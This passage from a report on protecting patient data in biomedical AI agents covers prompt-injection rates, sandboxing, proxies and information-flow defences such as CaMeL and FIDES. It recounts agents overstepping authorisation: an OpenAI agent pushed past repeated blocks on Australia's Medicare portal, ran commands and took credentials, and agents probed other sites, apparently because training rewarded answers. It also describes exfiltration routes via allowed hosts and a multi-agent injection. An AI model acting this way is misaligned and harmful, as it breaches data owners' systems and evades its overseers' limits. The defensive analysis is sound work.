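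A later and far larger survey, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and found no tool poisoning. The scanner looked for known patterns of wording, so it would have missed disguised instructions. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust all such counts. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers for at least one risk, but fewer than half of the alerts the team checked by hand were real, and different scanners often gave conflicting results.

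Openly poisoned tools are probably rare in the official registry, then, but nobody has a good estimate for disguised ones. A laboratory that uses a few well-known servers may be at greater risk from later changes to them. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had changed what they described or where they pointed while every identifier stayed the same. Of these servers, 370 had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but the registry doesn't alert users or distinguish a routine move from a takeover. It also keeps no record of tool descriptions, so an operator could rewrite one without leaving a trace there. A laboratory that inspects its annotation server only at installation learns little about the server its agent will be using a month later.

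### How well current models resist

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, was for some time the standard test of injection. It has 97 realistic tasks, such as handling email and making bank transfers, and 629 security test cases. It is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are long out of date and it predates MCP, so it doesn't cover attacks through MCP tool descriptions. The models tested in MCP Security Bench, from 2025 or earlier, are also several generations behind.

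Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and these results improved rapidly during 2026. Anthropic's February card reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By June, attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8, according to the Fable 5 system card (cited in Digital Applied, 2026). These attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker adjusts the wording to the model's behaviour. The February and June figures may come from different tests, so the drop isn't an exact measure of progress. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection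 than GPT-5.6 Sol.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came through the chat window, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. A laboratory's research agent gets nearly all its untrusted text through those channels, so a low failure rate against direct attacks isn't enough to show that the agent is safe.

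Filters that screen text before it reaches the model help somewhat. Zhang and colleagues tried one that cut the average success rate of attacks from 40% to 29%, but it also cut the share of users' tasks completed from 57% to 49%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own filter and found that one configuration referred 68.5% of all traffic to a person for review, which is more than any laboratory could sustain for an agent that reads thousands of documents.

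### What a low success rate adds up to

If each hostile document has a probability p of succeeding, and the agent reads k of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose the laboratory's agent reads 5,000 documents in a year and ten of them, or one in 500, are hostile. At the 0.41% rate for Fable 5, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9959¹⁰, or about 4%. At the 2.09% rate for Opus 4.8 it is about 19%, and at February's 17.8% it is about 86%. The improvement in models therefore greatly reduces the risk to a single laboratory, though many would still hesitate to accept a 4% yearly chance of leaking 150 people's exomes.

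The share of hostile documents is a guess, and one in 500 may be far too high. The calculation also wrongly assumes that attempts are independent. If they were, February's rate of 17.8% would have reached 79% after eight tries. VentureBeat reports that the actual rate after 200 tries was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A model that resists an attack once will often resist similar ones, so the formula tends to overstate the danger of repeated attempts.

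An attacker has better odds across many laboratories. Suppose an attacker planted one hostile text in a popular package or a widely read paper, and agents with all three conditions read it in 10,000 laboratories, roughly as many as run Biomni. A success rate of 0.41% would mean about 41 thefts, and the attacker wouldn't need to know in advance which laboratories would be affected. The lack of independence is less reassuring here, because many laboratories use the same few models. An attacker could privately test wordings on a public model, publish only the one that works, and then succeed much more often than 0.41% of the time against every agent running that model.

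None of these rates was measured on real patient data. The 0.41% comes from coding tasks, and the personal details in MCP Security Bench were invented. A biomedical agent might resist injected instructions better because medical records are plainly sensitive. It might also do worse, because its normal work includes sending variants and clinical features to outside services, and one more such request would hardly look unusual.

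## Agents that enter systems they were not authorised to use

An agent can also endanger data that its user has never held. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was looking up public health spending got into an Australian government server and read non-public files. Nobody told it to break in, and no published account mentions planted instructions.

### The Medicare statistics incident

Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research task, to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was in training, was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

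The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), which publishes national health statistics. It then tried a statistics portal where anyone can generate reports on spending under Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked several of its requests, but the agent tried other approaches until it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so published accounts give both dates.

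OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare breach for almost two months. In July its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and OpenAI's security team then reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs. The team had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the affected portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

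### How the accounts changed

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the first public account on 24 September. He said that the agent had found a way around repeated blocks, opened public and non-public files, and written files to the server (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He also said that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that there was no evidence of harm to any individual. OpenAI initially gave a similar but milder account, saying that the exposure involved aggregate data and file names, but no patient records (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*, 2026).

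A day later, the news site The Record questioned whether there had been a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the portal's code and found that it directed visitors to a guest endpoint, a server address that required no login. The portal had needed no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also signed guests in automatically. Any visitor could read the internal file names listed in the code. The files written to the server might have been chart images, which the portal had long created whenever someone requested a chart. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin that it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

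OpenAI conceded much more on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it apologised and said its models had accessed government websites in ways they weren't authorised to. According to Stanciuc's account of the post, the agent ran commands on the Medicare server, took internal files and login credentials, and left files of its own behind. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggested that the credentials might explain the government's alarm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

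The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's timeline, which draws on them, quotes an email of 10 September in which OpenAI told the agency that its model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back.

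The email largely settles the dispute over whether there was a break-in. The portal was carelessly open, and The Record's finding explains how the agent could reach the server without a password. But the agent went well beyond what the portal offered guests, who can request a report but don't normally run commands on the machine that produces it. The test file also rules out the suggestion that the agent wrote only chart images.

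OpenAI told the agency on 10 September that it had no evidence the model had accessed any credentials, but said on 28 September that the model had taken some. The later statement is more believable, since the company had had more time to examine the run and had no reason to exaggerate. None of the accounts describes the model using the credentials.

All the accounts agree that the agent took no patient records. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, say the portal contained private information, which is hard to reconcile with Albanese's description, but they also say the agent didn't access individuals' medical records. Outsiders can't check this directly. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote, and much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's own review.

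OpenAI's post also covered three other agencies. Stanciuc gives these details:

| Agency | What the models did | What they obtained | When OpenAI told the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | Ran commands on the server | Internal files and login credentials | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used a key left in the open | Survey totals | 10 September |
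| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Used login credentials embedded in a public crime map | System settings and logs | 18 September |
| AIHW | Tried to bypass access controls | Apparently only public data | 24 September |

By October OpenAI had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Similar attempts at other data sites

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that agents had tried to break into other public data sites while doing equally mundane work. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) bases this finding on the public records of a web security service. Agents with restricted internet access had used the service, which opens web pages on request, to reach pages they couldn't open themselves. The records included attacks on the University of New Mexico's digital library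 and on Data USA, a statistics site, in late May. Agents also attacked AIHW on 20 and 21 June, just after the Medicare breach.

In each case, the agents turned to hacking after ordinary ways of getting the data had failed. They made only a few attempts per site, and none seems to have worked, although the public records are incomplete. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and AIHW to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. This is good circumstantial evidence but not proof. OpenAI told The Record that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

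A week later the team described a failed attempt on a US Department of Education website (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*). Records show that the site received more than 200,000 requests on 17 June. The requests appear to match a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure facts online. It asked which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those used the settings needed to answer the question. The team found no case in these records where agents reached information that wasn't already public.

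*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a separate 48-hour investigation, found that agents had probed a wider set of sites, including the Mayo Clinic's, and had reached some test versions of websites. Because records were missing, the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data.

Other developers' models have behaved in related ways. An October entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* reports that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs, though it doesn't establish that any succeeded. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

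### Why an agent pushes past a refusal

These agents most likely enter unauthorised systems because their training rewarded finding answers and rarely penalised how they found them. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an honest report that the figure isn't available. An agent that stops when a site refuses its request scores 0. If it tries a workaround instead, its expected score is the probability that the workaround succeeds, which is above 0 even when success is unlikely. Training that reinforces high-scoring behaviour will therefore tend to reinforce workarounds.

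A penalty helps only if someone detects the workaround. If reviewers catch it with probability d and deduct c points, the expected score becomes

q − dc,

and stopping is the better choice only when dc is greater than q. For a workaround that succeeds 5% of the time and that reviewers catch 1% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 5 points, or five times the reward for a correct answer. OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare run, so the chance of a penalty during training may have been close to zero.

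This is a simplified picture, and OpenAI's actual scoring rules may have differed. Cable and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with agents having learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, but doesn't prove it. The records show simple lookups in November 2025, ways around access limits in March 2026, and attempted break-ins in May and June. The November records are the weakest evidence because they may come from different agents.

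Benchmarks may add to the problem because nearly all their questions have answers. An agent that has practised on thousands of these questions has had little reason to conclude that it can't get the data. In research, that conclusion is often correct. For example, a repository may hold exactly the comparison group a study needs but refuse to release it because the participants consented only to research on another disease.

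Developers can't simply train agents to give up at the first failure, because persistence also makes them useful. Links break, servers time out and databases change their addresses, and a good research assistant tries again or looks elsewhere. But a refusal and a fault both reach the model as a short piece of text from a failed tool call. An agent that has learned mainly to recover from errors may treat "access denied" the same way as "file not found", even though they call for different responses.

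### Reachable and authorised

Permission to access data comes from whoever controls it, through an agreement, a site's terms of use or the evident purpose of a page. A server may still respond to requests that nobody has authorised. Visitors to the Medicare portal were allowed to generate reports but not to run commands, even though the server carried them out. Similarly, any visitor could find the login credentials in the New South Wales crime map, but the bureau presumably put them there for the map to use.

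An owner who leaves data open can't fairly complain when an agent reads it on a page that the site itself sends visitors to. The Record's evidence would have been a strong defence if the agent had only followed the site's directions. But an owner can still object when an agent uses a key it merely came across. An agent can't always tell which situation it is in, but it often has clues. The site may already have refused the same data by another route, or the credentials may carry someone else's name. Albanese's government said it would seek advice on whether the Medicare access was also a crime.

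The distinction matters more for controlled-access data, because approval there typically covers one data set and one stated purpose, which a password can't express.

### An agent with a researcher's credentials

Suppose the laboratory in the invented study lets its agent log in to the repository as the researcher. The researcher has approval for the 150 exomes and, under a separate agreement, for a data set restricted to cancer research. The same login opens both, so if the agent needs a comparison group, it can download the cancer data without guessing a password. The repository's staff would see an approved user downloading an approved data set. The Medicare portal blocked the agent several times, but nothing would stop it here.

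If the repository refused a request, the agent might try a colleague's credentials, much as OpenAI's models used a stray key in Victoria and embedded credentials in New South Wales. The consequences could be worse, because a repository's credentials can give access to individual genomes, while the agents in the Australian cases obtained statistics, settings and files.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often this would happen. The Medicare agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, whereas a laboratory would probably use a public product. The laboratory also wouldn't be grading its agent during the work, though habits from training can persist. On the other hand, an agent doesn't need hacking skills to misuse valid credentials.

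The laboratory can reduce the risk by giving the agent its own credentials, limited to the one data set and set to expire when the project ends. These limits work even if the model ignores its instructions. Other people's keys shouldn't be on the same server. It is also worth telling the agent to stop and ask when a site refuses access, and that "the data are not available to us" is an acceptable result. An explicit rule worked in the LeakBench test, but that test concerned an analysis, and no website refused the agent what it needed.

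A laboratory also has far fewer runs to check than OpenAI did, so it could review the agent's logins and downloads the same day. If it found that the agent had exceeded its authorised access, it might have a legal duty to report the breach. It should also contact the repository's security staff directly rather than write to a general inbox.

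## Isolation and limits on outbound connections

A laboratory can limit what an agent discloses, without relying on the model's judgement, by running the agent in a sandbox. This is an isolated computing environment that restricts the files, processes and networks the agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving a prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt's routine-looking steps included sending login credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the agent's own user, the model had little sign that they were malicious. A rule blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the transfer whether or not the model detected the attack.

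A sandbox has several layers, and each one stops some disclosures but not others.

### Files

The file layer determines which files the agent can open. In the invented study, the laboratory could give the agent a read-only folder with the 150 variant files and the clinical table, and an empty folder for its results. The agent then can't use a colleague's credentials or read another project's data, because those files don't exist in its environment. This layer does little to protect the 150 participants' data, since the agent needs to read it for the study.

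A read-only folder can still contain secrets. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files to remove before giving an agent access, such as cloud credentials and the settings files where programmers often keep API keys. Secrets are easy to miss. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes a healthcare technology company that found 12 keys in one agent's startup file. The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own configuration files, because commands in them often run outside the sandbox, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns.

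### Processes

Process isolation keeps the agent's code from taking over the rest of the server. It comes in three main strengths:

- **A container** gives a program its own view of files, processes and networks. It shares the server's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let hostile code escape.
- **A user-space kernel**, such as gVisor, sits between the container and the real kernel and handles most of the program's requests itself. Hostile code would have to break through gVisor first.
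- **A small virtual machine**, such as one run by Firecracker, has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware helps to keep it separate.

The stronger options add less overhead than one might expect. According to Anthropic, a Firecracker machine starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. gVisor barely slows pure calculation, but it can make a program that constantly opens and closes files 10 to 200 times slower. Maiti reports a slowdown of only 20% to 40% for reading files from start to finish, which is closer to what the laboratory's scripts do.

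Process isolation can stop a malicious package from reading other research groups' data on the same server, but it doesn't stop data from leaving over the network. An agent in a perfectly isolated virtual machine with an open internet connection could still send out every exome it can read. Isolation also makes the agent harder to monitor. Anthropic found that its customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machines it used for one product, so a hospital would need another way to collect logs.

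### Name lookups

Before a program contacts a website, it normally gets the site's numeric address from a name server. These lookups can leak data even if the connection never opens, because the program can put data in the name it looks up and the lookup may travel to an outside server. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted name servers. A stricter rule is to answer only lookups for permitted hosts. That stops leaks through lookups, but a program that already has a numeric address doesn't need one, so the laboratory still has to block the connections themselves.

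### The outbound proxy

The usual way to block connections is to give the sandbox no network access except a channel to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests. The proxy checks each destination against a list of permitted hosts, refuses the rest and keeps a log. With such a proxy, the malware in the PyPI incident could have collected files but not sent them to its own server, and an agent looking for a comparison group couldn't try to break into an unlisted site.

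A basic proxy cannot read encrypted traffic, so it relies on the destination name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code can sometimes use this to reach a host that isn't on the list of allowed hosts. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check the actual request, but it is more work to maintain.

The proxy also misses connections that start outside the laboratory's environment. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, remote MCP servers connect to OpenAI's service rather than to the user's environment. If the laboratory set up its annotation tool this way, participants' variants would pass from the model's provider to the annotation service without reaching the laboratory's proxy.

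### Credentials

The proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key before forwarding the request. Because the agent never has the key, it can't print it, save it in a notebook or send it to an attacker. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source agent platform that applies the same idea to MCP servers. Each server runs in its own container, and only the container that needs a secret receives it.

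This prevents the theft of a key but not its misuse, since an agent whose requests carry the researcher's login could still download the cancer data set. The credentials therefore also need to be narrow in scope, and NVIDIA recommends issuing them for a specific task.

Few published accounts describe all these layers working together. Maiti's comes closest, with a design for nine agents that combines gVisor, a credential proxy and a separate list of permitted hosts for each agent. Maiti says in the abstract that the company deployed this architecture, but later calls the full version a "migration target". The most advanced machines then in use filtered name lookups and logged traffic, but had neither gVisor nor the credential proxy. Maiti, who works for the company, says the design directly addresses nine of eleven known attack patterns, but bases this claim on reasoning about the design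 rather than on a test.

### Three real configurations

Three systems from 2026 show how differently developers restrict biomedical agents:

| | RESCUE | BioStudyBench | Biomni evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Hospital patient records | Public health data | Published single-cell data |
| Permitted connections | Internal model endpoint, hospital database | Listed data and package hosts, literature tools | Model API |
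| Switched off | Tracing, web browsing | Web search | Data lake, MCP servers, self-critique |
| Purpose of the limits | Protect patients | Protect the test | Protect the test |

*RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to search the records of Boston Children's Hospital for patients who may have a rare disease and should be offered genetic sequencing. The agents can do this without web access because everything they need is in the hospital's records. They searched the records of 175,842 patients. A genetic counsellor reviewed 15 of the strongest candidates who had apparently had no later genetic work-up, and judged 12 worth contacting about a test.

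The hospital sent all model calls to an internal Azure OpenAI endpoint that met US health privacy rules, and it turned off tracing and web browsing so that the agents wouldn't accidentally send patient data out. Liu and colleagues say that no identifiable health information leaves the hospital's firewall. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, so the hospital presumably reaches the model through a private connection under a contract rather than running it on its own machines. Turning off a browsing tool doesn't prevent code from opening a connection, so a hospital copying this design should also block connections at the network level.

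BioStudyBench and the Biomni evaluation had stricter network rules, but these were meant to stop agents from retrieving published answers, not to prevent patient data from leaking. Li and colleagues found that none of the 8,071 records returned by BioStudyBench's tools was dated after the cutoff. This shows that the filter on incoming material worked, but the check did not cover what the agents sent out.

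When Zhang and Li (2026) evaluated Biomni for *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, they refused name lookups for every host except the model API and gave any program the agent started a proxy address that led nowhere. Biomni ran without its data lake, the collection of reference files it normally uses. They later checked the transcripts of all 2,944 runs in their study, which also covered other agents, and found no access outside the sandbox. Checking afterwards is enough for a benchmark, because its designers can discard a bad run, but not for a hospital, which can't take back a patient's record once it has leaked.

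Biomni answered all 18 questions correctly under these limits, but the questions were too easy to show how well an agent can do new research without a connection. The same model, running in a different harness, got 89% of the answers right without seeing any data.

### Why a permitted host can still receive data

A list of permitted hosts controls where data goes, but not what the agent sends there. An annotation service has to accept variants, and a search engine has to accept text. A code repository accepts whole files, uploaded from the laboratory's account or anyone else's. If the laboratory permits all three, its agent can disclose participants' data without contacting a forbidden host.

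A security report about Claude Cowork showed Anthropic that files could leave the product's sandbox through the connection to Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. The company had thought of its list of allowed hosts as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that lets the agent do anything the host allows a visitor to do. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that inspects the requests themselves. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports a similar finding by the security company Lasso, that data could leave Nvidia's sandboxed agent environment through approved connections without breaking its policy.

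Before letting an agent connect to a host, the laboratory should ask what data the host accepts, who can read that data afterwards, and whether the agent could work without the host.

### Local copies of reference databases

It is safest if the agent doesn't need to send data to an external server. For example, Ensembl's Variant Effect Predictor (VEP), a free program that predicts the effects of genetic variants, can use either a public server or a downloaded copy of the reference data. Ensembl's *Variant Effect Predictor Annotation sources* explains that the public server receives only the variants' coordinates, but that even this may be unsuitable for private data. VEP's offline mode makes no network connections.

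Offline mode can't look up a variant by its identifier or find known structural variants (large rearrangements of DNA) that overlap one in the data. To write variants' standard names, it needs a separate download of the reference genome.

The reference data also go out of date. Release 116 came out in June 2026, according to Ensembl's *Variant Effect Predictor Download and install*, but its human data include ClinVar only up to September 2025. Even on the day of release, an agent using it could miss nine months of new evidence about which variants cause disease.

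Missing frequencies could cause a less obvious error. The downloaded data lack some variants found in gnomAD, a large database of variant frequencies, until another archive has registered them, so VEP reports no frequency for them. If the agent's script treats a blank as "never seen before", it may keep a fairly common variant as a candidate for a rare disease. The laboratory can fix both problems by downloading newer ClinVar and gnomAD files and adding them to VEP, which can read them offline.

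### Read-only requests and limits on size

The proxy can restrict the kinds of request the agent sends to the hosts it needs. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that permits only the web methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information rather than submit it. NVIDIA says its OpenShell sandbox can set finer rules, for each program, method and path on a site. The laboratory could let its annotation program look up variants while blocking every other program from the same site.

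Limits on outbound connections can block ordinary file uploads and posts to a public repository, but a read-only request can still carry a participant's details in its web address.

Limits on the size and number of requests prevent large leaks better than small ones. Suppose the proxy permits 1,000 annotation requests a day of up to 1 kilobyte each, so at most 1 megabyte can leave daily. If the 150 variant files total 1.5 gigabytes, sending them all would take 1,500 days, or about four years. But the clinical table, at 100 bytes per participant, is only 15 kilobytes and would fit in 15 requests. Five bytes can hold the 33 bits needed to single out one person in the world.

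A tight size limit also won't work for the connection to a hosted model, which carries the most data, because the model must receive the agent's full context at every step.

### Human approval

A laboratory could require a person to approve each outgoing request, but people tire of approving things. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness. Still, a researcher who has just approved 50 ordinary variant lookups is unlikely to examine the 51st closely enough to notice that it includes a patient's age or symptom.

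A sandbox can make human approval more useful by reducing the number of actions a person has to review. When Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox with no network access by default, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. The laboratory could likewise let the agent analyse data without interruption and require approval only for unusual events, such as contacting a new host. NVIDIA advises asking for approval each time, because an attacker could exploit a saved approval. The reviewer should also see the full text of the request, since a summary such as "query annotation service" doesn't show whether the request includes a participant's age.

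### The invented study, redesigned

In a safer version of the study, the agent runs in a small virtual machine with one read-only data folder and a scratch folder that the laboratory deletes after each run. Each of its former connections changes:

| Connection | New arrangement | What the laboratory loses |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Runs on the laboratory's own server | Access to the strongest models |
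| Variant annotation | VEP offline, with newer ClinVar and gnomAD files | Some lookups, and updates between downloads |
| Literature search | A researcher searches separately | Searches during the analysis |
| Software packages | Staff install fixed versions beforehand | New packages during a run |
| Data repository | A researcher downloads approved data beforehand | Automatic access to comparison groups |

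The choice of model matters most because the model receives whatever the agent's scripts print. BioStudyBench gives a rough idea of how much performance a laboratory would lose by running a model locally. The best model with downloadable weights, GLM 5.3, passed 81.3% of tasks, compared with 94.7% for the best closed models, a difference of about three tasks in 25. A laboratory with modest hardware might lose much more, since Qwen3.8 27B, the weakest model tested and probably one of the easiest to run, passed only 56%.

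If this loss is too great, the laboratory could use a hosted model that its data agreement permits and make that the sandbox's only outside connection. The company hosting the model would still receive participants' data, and the laboratory would have to trust the contract and the company's security.

With a local model, the sandbox needs no outside connection, so neither an injected instruction nor a malicious package would have a direct way to send the exomes out. The agent's report and code could still contain participants' details, so these files also need an output check before a researcher copies them out.

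Researchers would probably most notice the loss of literature search during the analysis. If the agent finds a variant in an unexpected gene, it can't look the gene up and revise its plan. It has to record the question and wait for a researcher to return with papers, which could take several hours instead of a few seconds. A study that will take months can easily tolerate such delays, but a hospital using a similar agent to diagnose a critically ill newborn might have good reason to keep more connections open.

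## Tracking sensitive data through an agent's steps

A proxy with a list of permitted hosts treats two requests to the annotation service alike, even if one contains a participant's age. Information-flow control can distinguish them because it labels data by sensitivity and trust, passes the labels on to whatever the agent derives from that data, and checks them before each tool call. Like the proxy, it works outside the model.

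### The rule

Each value x has two labels. The confidentiality label R(x) is the set of people and organisations allowed to read it. The trust label t(x) is 1 if the value comes from a trusted source and 0 if an outsider could have written it. When the agent derives a value y from x₁ to xₙ,

R(y) = R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ) and t(y) = min(t(x₁), …, t(xₙ)).

Only those allowed to read all of a step's inputs may read its result, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Suppose the laboratory and the repository may read the exomes, while the laboratory and a clinic may read the clinical table. Only the laboratory may read a file that joins the two.

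*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a tool call. Let a be the data in the call and D the set of everyone who would receive it.

1. D must be a subset of R(a), so that every recipient is a permitted reader.
2. If the call is consequential, such as one that sends an email or overwrites a file, nothing untrusted may have influenced the model's decision to make it.

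The simplest way to enforce the second condition is to give the model's whole context one label, because nobody can reliably tell which sentence in the context led to a particular call. The table applies both conditions to the invented study, assuming that the model runs locally and that only the laboratory may read the participants' data.

| Step | Context label afterwards | Does the step go ahead? |
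|---|---|---|
| The researcher types a goal that names the disease | Trusted, public | Yes |
| The agent searches PubMed for the disease | Untrusted, public | Yes, because the query is public |
| A script prints the rare variants | Untrusted, laboratory only | Yes, because nothing leaves the sandbox |
| The agent sends the variants to the annotation service | Unchanged | No, because the service isn't a permitted reader |
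| The agent tries to upload the clinical table to a public repository, as a hostile paper instructs | Unchanged | No, it fails both conditions |
| The agent tries to overwrite the laboratory's analysis plan | Unchanged | No, because a paper may have influenced the change |
| The agent saves a draft report in its scratch folder | Unchanged | Yes, and the file inherits both labels |

Costa and colleagues assume that adversaries can't see the traffic between an agent and a hosted model, and their policies don't check it. A laboratory using a hosted model would have to decide separately whether the company running it may read the data.

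The rule stops the upload, but it also blocks work the researcher wants, because after one search the agent cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the run. Two designs reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model takes the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes the whole task as a Python program before any tool runs. The quarantined model extracts what the program needs from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL as a break from two and a half years of little progress.

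CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program. A hostile paper might cause the quarantined model to return the wrong gene, which would spoil the analysis, but it couldn't add an upload. Text can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs and what data goes into a permitted call. The policies protect against the second problem, but Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that their quality depends on the person who wrote them for each tool.

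Reports differ widely on how many tasks an agent can complete with CaMeL in place. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the 2024 injection benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an earlier figure of 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL's released code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%) were completed. The paper promotes a rival system, and the code had to be adapted to run, so the 30% may be unfairly low. Still, a laboratory that installs CaMeL shouldn't count on it completing 77% of tasks.

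The guarantee can also fail when agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent fetched the records, and the second summarised them and included the summary in its request to the third. The third agent's planning model treated the hidden instruction as part of the user's request, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Research systems with separate agents for search and analysis could fail the same way. To prevent this, the team sent instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In its tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels.

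### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the model plan one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context has, FIDES stores the data and shows the model a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the contents. If the task requires information from the contents, the model can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold a hidden instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

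With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, whereas 152 succeeded against an undefended agent. With the checks off, 21 succeeded, so hiding the text wasn't enough by itself. The cost in completed tasks, using GPT-4o and with no attack under way, was considerable:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
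| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent with the same policy checks. Its completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no defence. A stronger model narrows this gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models are much stronger than o1.

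Biomedical research may suffer more than office work. Only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks required the agent to see some data before it could choose its next call, compared with 44% of banking tasks. A genomic analysis nearly always requires this, since the genes that pass filtering determine what to look up next. The test also provides little evidence about secrecy, because it hid untrusted data from the model but not confidential data, and it didn't use the restricted answer types.

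### Newer systems

A research agent mostly writes code, and nobody can reliably predict from a command what it will read or send. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies labels while the code runs. It records each file a command opens and each server it contacts, then combines their labels into one. It holds back file changes until the command ends, so it can still discard them. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can recall them.

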